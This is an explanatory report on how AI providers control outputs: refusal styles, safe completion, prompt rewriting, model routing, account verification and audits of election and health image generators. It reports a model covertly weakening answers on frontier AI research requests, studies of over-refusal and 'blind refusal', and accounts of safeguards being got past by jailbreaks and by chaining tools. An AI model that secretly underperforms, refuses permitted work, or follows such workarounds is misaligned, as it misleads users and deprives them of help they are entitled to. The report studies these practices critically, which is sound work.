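During 2025, OpenAI moved away from refusing whole subjects. In February, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to "intellectual freedom" without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping safeguards against real harm. The launch of image generation in ChatGPT the following month tested that commitment, because images can offend people much faster than text.

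In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained that the company no longer wanted its models to turn down sensitive subjects wholesale, and would instead try to identify the particular uses that could hurt people. Jang argued that broad restrictions feel safest to the people who write them, because those people can easily imagine the harm a picture could do but rarely count the jokes, ideas and useful work that a ban prevents.

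Some of the old refusals followed no clear rule. The model had declined to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. OpenAI decided against a complete ban on swastikas because the symbol also appears in educational and cultural material, and worked instead on recognising harmful uses. It let public figures opt out of being depicted, so that its staff would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. It chose tighter limits for users under 18.

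Jang's essay explains OpenAI's reasons but doesn't measure the effect. OpenAI's tests for the same launch suggest that refusals still didn't separate allowed from prohibited requests well near the limits of the policy. As described earlier, adding the chat model's refusals to the filters more than doubled wrongful rejections on red-team prompts.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5. Earlier training had largely taught the model to decide whether a prompt was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. Safe completion focuses instead on the reply, training the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, so it may answer part of a question or answer in general terms. For example, it could tell a user asking about igniting fireworks that commercial igniters have published specifications and that a licensed operator should do the wiring, without listing the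 energies that set off particular explosive mixtures. OpenAI reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful than refusal-based training did, especially on dual-use questions.

OpenAI updated its rules to match a month later. Its *Model Release Notes* record that the September 2025 version of the Model Spec changed the style of refusal to safe completion. Under the version OpenAI published in October 2025, the model was to follow instructions except in specific categories that "require refusal or safe completion".

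Someone who receives an outright refusal, such as "I can't help with that", knows that the model has withheld something, but someone who receives a smooth, general partial answer may think it is complete. OpenAI expected the change to make replies more transparent about safety limits, which depends on replies indicating what has been left out.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values and gives the model more responsibility for judging situations its instructions do not cover. One of the values is to minimise harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

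Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new text has a longer discussion of following the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. When a request is unclear, the model should try to cover the likely meanings, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It might therefore ask the firework user what kind of display they are planning, a question that both a technician and a bomb-maker willing to lie could easily answer.

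### How models word a refusal

Models also differ in how they decline. A refusal between people can embarrass the person who asked, so people often soften it with an apology or an excuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do the same. It classifies their refusals using ideas from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context.

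Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models should decline, and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. They developed their categories over three rounds of trial coding. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed perfectly on whether the model had complied and what reason it gave. GPT-5.5 labelled all 3,200 replies and matched the human labels for the reason in 72 of 77 cases.

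The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. A separate safety filter blocked another 2%. The models refused the remaining 77% in their own words. The table shows the main forms of refusal, with invented replies to the firework question.

| Form of refusal | Invented example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Inability | "I have no access to ignition data." | 1% |
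| The provider's rules | "My guidelines don't allow this." | 6% |
| Harm, law or morality | "This could be used to hurt people." | 70% |
| Offer of other help | "I could explain how fireworks get their colours." | 55% |
| Safer help in the same reply | A short guide to hiring a display operator | 39% |

A refusal can take only one of the first four forms, and it can also include either kind of alternative. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can".

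Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly place the blame on the user. This seems too strong for some of the replies, because the category includes plain statements about danger or the law as well as moral criticism. But the researchers separately recorded whether a reply condemned the request, and many did. Even on suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals condemned what the user had in mind, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and suggested that the user see a mental health professional if they were thinking of harming others. Li and colleagues thought that sympathetic replies like this could also sound like a diagnosis and provoke the user to argue.

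Models differed widely in how they worded refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a reason based on harm, law or morality in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models also mostly gave no reason. Apologies were once standard in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but have almost vanished from the newer ones. Model size did not consistently explain the differences. The two Llama models worded their refusals almost identically, but the larger of two Qwen models apologised in 61% of its refusals and the smaller in 14%. Letting a model reason before it replied changed the rates by only two percentage points on average. The provider's training probably accounts for most of the variation.

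These styles are stable in aggregate. When the researchers collected a fresh set of replies from 13 of the models, the rate of each feature changed by about three percentage points on average. This stability concerns how models refuse, not whether they refuse a particular request. All the prompts were harmful, so the study could not measure over-blocking, and it did not measure how users reacted.

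The reasons that would often be most useful to someone contesting a refusal were the least common. Only 6% of refusals mentioned the provider's rules, so most users would not learn that a policy existed or which part of it applied. A stated reason is also weak evidence of the real cause, as with ChatGPT's explanations in DeVilling's test.

### Refusals as a lever for regulators

A regulator can ask for a filter's threshold, its list of banned terms or a log of the requests it blocked. A refusal trained into the model has no equivalent setting. The regulator can require a provider to publish its rules, or to show that the model declines certain requests often enough, but nobody can identify the parameters that contain a rule about bombs and check that they are correct.

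OpenAI publishes each version of the Model Spec, which helps outsiders track changes. Mowshowitz compared two versions line by line and objected that the description of the top-level rules now gives less emphasis to preventing physical harm. A regulator could make the same comparison, but could not assume that the model had changed to match. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) warns that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and that only practical use can show how closely the models follow it.

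Measuring how reliably a model refuses takes many attempts. If a model refuses 3,000 test prompts in a row, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would answer fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. After only 100 refusals in a row, the tester could be equally confident only that it would answer fewer than about 3% of them. Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what users send, but people trying to get around a refusal will look for wordings the tester missed. OpenAI has released a set of tests that covers as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. Such tests can show that a model ignores a rule, but they include too few examples to show that it breaks the rule only rarely.

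Changing a trained refusal is also slow. A provider can add a word to a blocklist in minutes, but changing a trained refusal means preparing new examples, training the model again and checking that nothing else got worse. OpenAI revised the Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, and says it usually writes the text to describe how it expects its models to behave up to three months ahead.

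Providers also have faster but less precise options. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. This restored the earlier behaviour but also removed every improvement in the update. A provider can also change the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of each conversation, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to adjust the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. This requires no retraining, but there is again no guarantee that the model will follow the new instructions.

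The main advantage of a trained refusal is that the model can use everything in the conversation. If a question about gunshot wounds follows three chapters of a crime novel, the model can answer the part that the novelist needs. A word list cannot take that context into account, and most classifiers do so badly. A language model used as a filter can also use context, but it can only pass or block text, whereas the chat model can write a different answer.

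Models do not always use the context they have. Li and colleagues cite research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. A regulator that demanded fewer dangerous answers without also asking about wrongful refusals would encourage blind refusal, since the easiest way for a provider to comply is to train the model to decline more often.

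Unlike the provider's filters, refusals remain in an open-weight model after people download it. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, fully or partly complied with only 8% of the harmful prompts, the lowest rate of the 16 models. But anyone who downloads the model can use the same training methods to remove its refusals.

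## Rewritten prompts, model switching and account limits

A provider can change what a user gets without openly refusing a request. It can edit the prompt, pass the conversation to a different model, or vary the service according to who holds the account. These controls usually disrupt users less than a block does, but users may not notice when the provider gets one wrong.

### How a prompt changes before the image model receives it

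In many image tools, a language model rewrites the user's request into a longer description for the image model, following standing instructions from the provider. If a user types "infantry crossing a river under fire", the language model might add muskets, morning mist and blue coats. Some additions fill in details the image needs but the request left out, such as the soldiers' faces. Other edits carry out policy. The provider may instruct the language model to leave out blood or a living artist's style, and researchers have measured how often some tools remove politicians' names.

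Rewriting prompts to vary people's ethnicity can make images inaccurate. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Derek Leben extracted a set of OpenAI's instructions in December 2023. They required the language model to specify the gender and ancestry of people in an image, and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". A month later, that rule was no longer in the instructions. Suppose the list had five ancestries and the model chose one independently for each person. The chance of giving four soldiers from a single eighteenth-century Prussian regiment the right ancestry would be (1/5)⁴, or one in 625. The same rule might suit a picture of four office workers, but for the regiment it would nearly always produce a false picture unless the language model recognised the setting and made an exception.

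Developers can see some of these edits. In January 2024, one developer asked DALL·E 3 for a girl called Kate making pizza with friends, and found that the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. OpenAI's current Responses API still revises image prompts automatically and returns the new wording in a field called "revised_prompt". Users of an app built on the API see this wording only if the app's developer chooses to display it. The field does not show which instruction caused the change.

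OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that its tool's demographic choices might not match a particular place or culture, and said that the tool should follow users' explicit preferences. Specifying these details in the prompt may not always work, however. Popular AI cites a user of Adobe's Firefly who complained in September 2025 of unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. The complaint does not establish that Adobe rewrote the prompt, because the image model's training could also have produced the mixtures.

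Rewriting can also make a tool worse at following a precise request. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts to try to reproduce a target image. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over the older DALL·E 2. The extra detail might have helped people who had only a vague idea of what they wanted, but the history writer is closer to the people in the study because she or he already knows which uniforms belong in the picture.

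### Gemini's historical images in 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that, within three weeks, people were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused the generation of all images of people and published an explanation the next day.

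Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Google's users live all over the world, the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people in response to requests for subjects such as football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced an accurate picture.

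Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean extra training, standing instructions or edits to the prompt, so Google's account does not identify which control point failed. Whatever the mechanism, the product gave users a different picture from the one they had asked for without telling them that it was adjusting who appeared.

People caught the error because they knew what German soldiers looked like in the 1940s. If Gemini had made the same adjustment to a picture of a doctor, few would have noticed, and Google would have considered the result correct. Public scandals are therefore a poor guide to how often a provider makes hidden changes. Google's immediate remedy was much broader than the original control, since it stopped Gemini from drawing people.

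### Model switching in ChatGPT

Some chat products use a router, software that selects the model that answers each message. If the router classifies a message as sensitive, it passes the conversation to a model that the provider considers safer. The provider can change the router's criteria without retraining either model.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Bellan (2025) explains in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

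Testing began in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch. Asking is a weak substitute for notification because a user has to suspect a switch first. The router also works message by message, so a neutral question about the model might go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling reply.

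Paying subscribers objected to losing the model they had selected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints about model switches in conversations on emotional and legal subjects, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* notes that it was unclear how sensitive a message had to be to trigger a switch. Much of the anger concerned GPT-4o, an older model. Users had already complained that GPT-5 was less emotional, so someone who wrote to GPT-4o about a bereavement could suddenly get a cooler reply.

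OpenAI soon changed where it sent some of these conversations. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), from October, messages showing acute distress went to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so subscribers could no longer choose it. OpenAI also describes training and monitoring that help ChatGPT use signs of distress from earlier in a conversation to answer later messages more carefully, for example by leaving out harmful details. More careful replies from the same model could serve some of the same purposes as switching models.

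### Open and hidden switching at Anthropic

Anthropic uses switching mainly to keep dangerous technical abilities from most users. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran separate classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means copying the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. It argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal, and reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

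Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) suggests that the switch changes what users get. When the classifiers triggered, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Without them, the same underlying model was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Participants in an external bug bounty had not yet found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, after more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

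The original system card also disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answer, without telling the user, if it detected a request for help with developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day so that flagged requests would openly switch to Opus instead.

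*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the control. Attackers who can see when the model is switched can keep rewording their requests until the switching stops, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the control became visible.

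The argument is plausible, but it leaves out how much harm each mistake does. A researcher whose request falls back openly can rephrase it or use another tool, but one who unknowingly receives weakened code may spend days looking for a fault in their own design, or conclude that the model is bad at the task. Users also cannot report false positives they cannot see, so a provider's claim of "very few" is hard to check.

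Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was hidden. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison welcomed the visible notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 now handle flagged requests. Biology and frontier AI requests fall back to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8. The reply is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which previously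 fell back to another model.

Even with the notice, users may not understand why the model changed. The classifiers examine everything the model receives, including web pages, files and saved memories, so text a user never typed can trigger a switch. Developers using the API have to set up switching themselves, but they get a more specific explanation. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the response identifies the category of classifier that blocked the request. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before the model produces any output. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but it still charges for harmless requests blocked by mistake.

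Anthropic initially accepted many such mistakes in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. The classifier had a deliberate safety margin, which caught requests that were very likely harmless. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. That figure covers all fallbacks, not only mistaken ones. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch dangerous material, but the announcement does not give a miss rate.

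Switching users to another model can drive them away, even when the platform discloses the switch and the other model is capable. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic announced in September that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

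### Limits that depend on the account

Providers can also vary their controls based on what they know or guess about the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5, but it does not list the signals. Two people could therefore send identical prompts and get replies from different models, without being able to find out why.

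Providers often base limits on age, and some laws now require them to check it. A provider can ask for a date of birth, which a child can easily falsify, or estimate age from how someone uses the account. Suppose a provider estimates age for a million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to under-18s. If it identifies 90% of the under-18s and mistakes 5% of the adults for children, it would restrict 90,000 young people and 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. Such mistakes could affect many ordinary conversations, because OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section on under-18s since December 2025.

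An adult whose age is wrongly estimated can correct the mistake by showing an identity document, but this may disclose much more than their age, as in Lessig's example of a site for adults. Age estimation spares most users from handing over a document, but it gets some ages wrong and requires analysing every user's behaviour.

A suspension is more severe, because it stops a person's permitted requests along with the prohibited ones. A provider generally needs evidence of a pattern to justify one, so it has to keep records. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Fable models, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It says it does not use this data for training and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A suspended user may open another account unless the provider checks identity well enough to recognise them. A paywall, such as the one xAI put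 on some of Grok's image tools, makes this somewhat harder because payment details help to identify people.

Regional blocks usually rely on a user's network address, billing country or phone number. A virtual private network can disguise the network address by relaying the connection through another country, but it can't disguise the billing country or phone number. Providers can check an organisation's location more reliably through its registration. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after a US export control directive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, while still discussing access for other domestic and foreign partners. Access could therefore depend as much on an organisation's location as on its intended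 use.

### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, presents two products that share one underlying model but differ in the controls around it and in who may use it. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to general users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

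A hospital's security engineer might ask whether attackers could in practice exploit a newly published flaw in the hospital's patient record software. As with the firework question, a criminal could send the same prompt, so Fable would probably pass both requests to Opus 4.8. Verification gives Anthropic information that isn't in the prompt, so it can give the engineer a fuller answer without giving that answer to everyone.

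Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
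| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

With Defense Access, the engineer could use Mythos 5.2 to confirm the flaw. If the hospital wanted its own staff to build new attack tools, it would need Red Team Access. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in every tier and prohibits, for example, extortion and denial-of-service attacks. The limits also apply to other companies' products. A security firm may apply to use Mythos on a client's behalf, but it cannot yet sell a product that lets clients prompt the model themselves.

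Test results suggest that the general safeguards do not affect most other work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks with its safeguards on, while Mythos scored 75.3%. This single comparison is weak evidence about biology, where Anthropic still directs professional researchers to a separate life sciences verification programme.

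Applicants give up some privacy in return for access. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and most participants must let Anthropic retain their data. For the hospital, this is mostly paperwork. But Defense Access also covers malware analysis, and a journalist who wants to analyse spyware found on their own phone may have good reasons not to link that work to a passport.

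The rules also favour established institutions. An independent penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, cannot apply alone for Red Team Access. A small firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent work. These requirements make it harder for a criminal to set up a fake company, but also exclude some honest newcomers. A verified identity does not guarantee good intentions either, since an employee of an approved firm could misuse its account. Anthropic says it retains data to monitor misuse.

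Anthropic reviews each application for the highest tier in collaboration with the US government, so a foreign power company that wants its own grid tested depends partly on that government. Anthropic's classifiers may still block approved users' permitted work while the company refines them. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

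## How blocking differs between tools and over time

Each provider sets its own controls and can change them without telling anyone, so a prompt that fails in one tool may succeed in another, or in the same tool a week later. Outsiders usually cannot see the filters or the training data, but they can audit one or more tools by sending chosen prompts and recording the results. An audit shows what a user could have obtained, but often not which control point produced a given result.

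Many of these audits concern elections, because a fake photograph of a candidate could do damage in the last days before a vote, when there is little time to debunk it.

### Three image services before the 2024 US election

In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 40 prompts about the coming presidential election to four image tools. One prompt asked for a photo of Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed, and another for boxes of ballots in a dumpster. CCDH (2024) counted election disinformation in 41% of the 160 test runs, but results varied widely between the tools. According to the news site Verdict, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about the candidates, while Midjourney failed in 65% of its runs.

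The campaigners tested a small set of prompts about disinformation at a single point in time. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, drew their prompts from the news and sent the same ones every week for 18 weeks. They collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reputable and some not, and selected 25 for each of eight politicians. These were Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Biden and four Democrats then being considered for the vice-presidential nomination. When a politician had too few headlines, the researchers took one about Trump or Harris and swapped in the politician's name.

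GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph and then paraphrased that request, which gave 400 prompts. Each week from 4 August to 30 November, the researchers sent all 400 through the APIs of OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a less studied service aimed at artists.

| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
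| Requests blocked | 1,227 (17%) | 1,063 (15%) | 0 |
| Weekly pattern | Mostly 15% to 20% | Almost none, then about 64% from late October | None |
| Prompts blocked in all 18 weeks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Names removed by rewriting | Nearly always | No sign of it | No sign of it |

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares of prompts overall, but users would have experienced the two very differently. Stability AI blocked 15% of prompts over the full 18 weeks, but its rate was not close to 15% in any single week. It let almost everything through until two weeks before the vote. Its blocking rate then rose 85-fold in one week, to about 64%, and stayed high until two weeks after the vote. During this period, it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of prompts about the other politicians.

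Greene and colleagues found no clear change in Stability AI's policy to explain the jump. The timing and the focus on candidates strongly suggest that the company switched on a special setting for the election. If so, it came too late to stop someone from making a fake photograph of Harris in September and posting it in November.

OpenAI relied much more on prompt rewriting. Every prompt in the study named a politician, but only 1% still did after OpenAI rewrote them, and most of those used Vance as a first name ("a man named Vance"). A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for a "Caucasian male politician" campaigning. The rewritten prompts otherwise stayed close to the originals. Their weekly average cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, never fell below 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

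An audit that counted only blocks would have ranked OpenAI and Stability AI as about equally strict, because it would have missed OpenAI's removal of names from prompts. OpenAI's blocks left 5,973 requests, and if 1% of those kept a name, only about 60 requests naming a politician reached its image model. The equivalent figure is 6,137 for Stability AI and all 7,200 for StarryAI. Removing names probably did far more than blocking to stop DALL·E 3 from producing political deepfakes, although the study measured prompts and blocks, not how closely each picture resembled the politician.

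### Little agreement on what to block

OpenAI and Stability AI also mostly blocked different prompts. When at least one of them blocked a prompt in a given week, both did so only about 10% of the time. Random blocking at the same overall rates would have produced an overlap of about 9%. The researchers note that OpenAI's rewriting probably affects this comparison, because the two image models did not receive the same text.

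OpenAI's decisions also depended heavily on wording. It blocked both the original prompt and its paraphrase in only 25% of the cases where it blocked at least one of them, compared with 96% for Stability AI. Greene and colleagues think that rewriting probably explains this too. Of the prompts that OpenAI blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks, so most users whose prompt was blocked would have got an image by sending it in a different week.

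The only prompt that OpenAI blocked every week came from a Newsmax headline and described Harris staging a coup against Biden. Stability AI blocked two prompts every week. One described Senator Mark Kelly's daughter deleting posts about drugs and sex, and the other described a Pennsylvania Democrat accusing Governor Josh Shapiro of covering up sexual harassment. A filter for sexual content could have caught both without any rule about politicians, which would explain why Stability AI blocked them in August, when it blocked almost nothing else.

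A high blocking rate was not necessarily a good result in this study. Many of the prompts described ordinary events, such as Kelly giving a speech at a party dinner in Michigan. If that dinner never took place, a realistic fake of it could mislead people, but so could a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The figures show how consistently the services applied their controls, but not where the limit should have been.

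### Public figures in 2025

In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology leaders, at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok allowed all fifteen and that Meta AI blocked only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed only people who had registered a "cameo", which lets other users put them in videos.

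OpenAI required public figures to opt out if they did not want to appear in ChatGPT's images, but Sora required people to opt in before it could depict them. OpenAI justified the difference by pointing to the greater risk of deception from very realistic video and audio. The detection company Reality Defender got around Sora's restriction and made deepfakes within a day of Sora's release.

Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive tools in the Tow Center's tests until Google released a new image model that same month. Gemini then produced realistic images of Biden, Trump, Swift, Elon Musk and Andrew Cuomo, so the earlier results were outdated within weeks.

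Testing fifteen names is enough to distinguish Grok from Sora, but not to rank tools that block at similar rates. A tool may also allow a request to depict someone but lack the ability to do it accurately. Grok and Meta AI both allowed requests to draw Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but neither produced an accurate likeness.

### Fake election evidence in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools twice before the 2026 midterm elections, focusing on false evidence of fraud rather than pictures of candidates. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the first round in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The team asked several chatbots to write 100 prompts that would produce convincing evidence for false claims that recur at every election,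 such as rigged machines and stuffed ballot boxes. Most declined, but Grok wrote them, noting in one run that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

The team then used the prompts in image, video and audio tools. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that all six image generators produced fake election material. These fakes included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden said only that each tool had produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, so the first round cannot be used to rank the tools.

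Controls on text held up much better. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed six chatbots to agree with them. All six disputed every theory, although about a third of their replies contained a factual error. How well a company has trained its chatbot to argue against a false claim is evidently a poor guide to whether its image tool will illustrate that claim.

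The Brennan Center ran its image prompts again in October. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded that only one company had made real safety improvements. Ahmed (2026) identified it as OpenAI in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but by October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

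Two other tools had become more permissive. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing the same request in April. Gemini's images had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, although an invisible one remained. The other generators had changed little.

Ahmed also describes a difference between two versions of ChatGPT. In the first round, the slower version declined to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security, but offered one marked as fictional and would not remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. By October OpenAI had closed this gap, and the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo while the slower one refused outright. An auditor who tested only the slower version in spring would have missed the problem.

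Partial compliance can fail in a similar way. When the researchers asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. They gave this picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. Neither step looked like much of a violation on its own, because Runway's tool had left out the incriminating detail and Gemini only had to change some paper in an existing picture.

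### One company's record on politicians

OpenAI did much worse in a second test in late October. NewsGuard's French-language report *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had asked for images of named candidates, whereas the Brennan Center had asked for scenes of fraud. Both results can be right if OpenAI's controls covered ballots and official memos better than they covered embarrassing pictures of politicians.

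| Date | Audit | What OpenAI's tools did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | CCDH | ChatGPT Plus blocked every prompt about candidates |
| August to November 2024 | Greene and colleagues | The API blocked 17% of prompts and removed nearly all names from the rest |
| October 2025 | Tow Center | ChatGPT showed about half of the fifteen public figures at a protest |
| October 2026 | Brennan Center | ChatGPT drew cartoons in response to prompts about election fraud |
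| October 2026 | NewsGuard | The new image generator made false images of candidates in 80% of cases |

The audits used different prompts, so the table cannot be used to measure a trend precisely. Its general direction is consistent with OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to let users depict public figures who have not opted out. Someone judging by ChatGPT's record from early 2024 would have expected it to block NewsGuard's prompts.

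### Health images

Elections are an unusual subject because providers prepare for them. Misleading images about health attract less attention, and tools differ even more in how they block them. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (2026) tested ten image models and two video models on five themes. The prompts promoted sunbeds as safe, stigmatised overweight people, presented drinking in pregnancy as safe, showed vaping as healthy, or made smoking look cool to teenagers.

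The researchers wrote ten versions of the prompt for each theme and sent each version twice to every image model, for 1,000 submissions in all. Two reviewers independently judged whether each result could harm public health, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers classified 521 of the images, or 52%, as potentially harmful.

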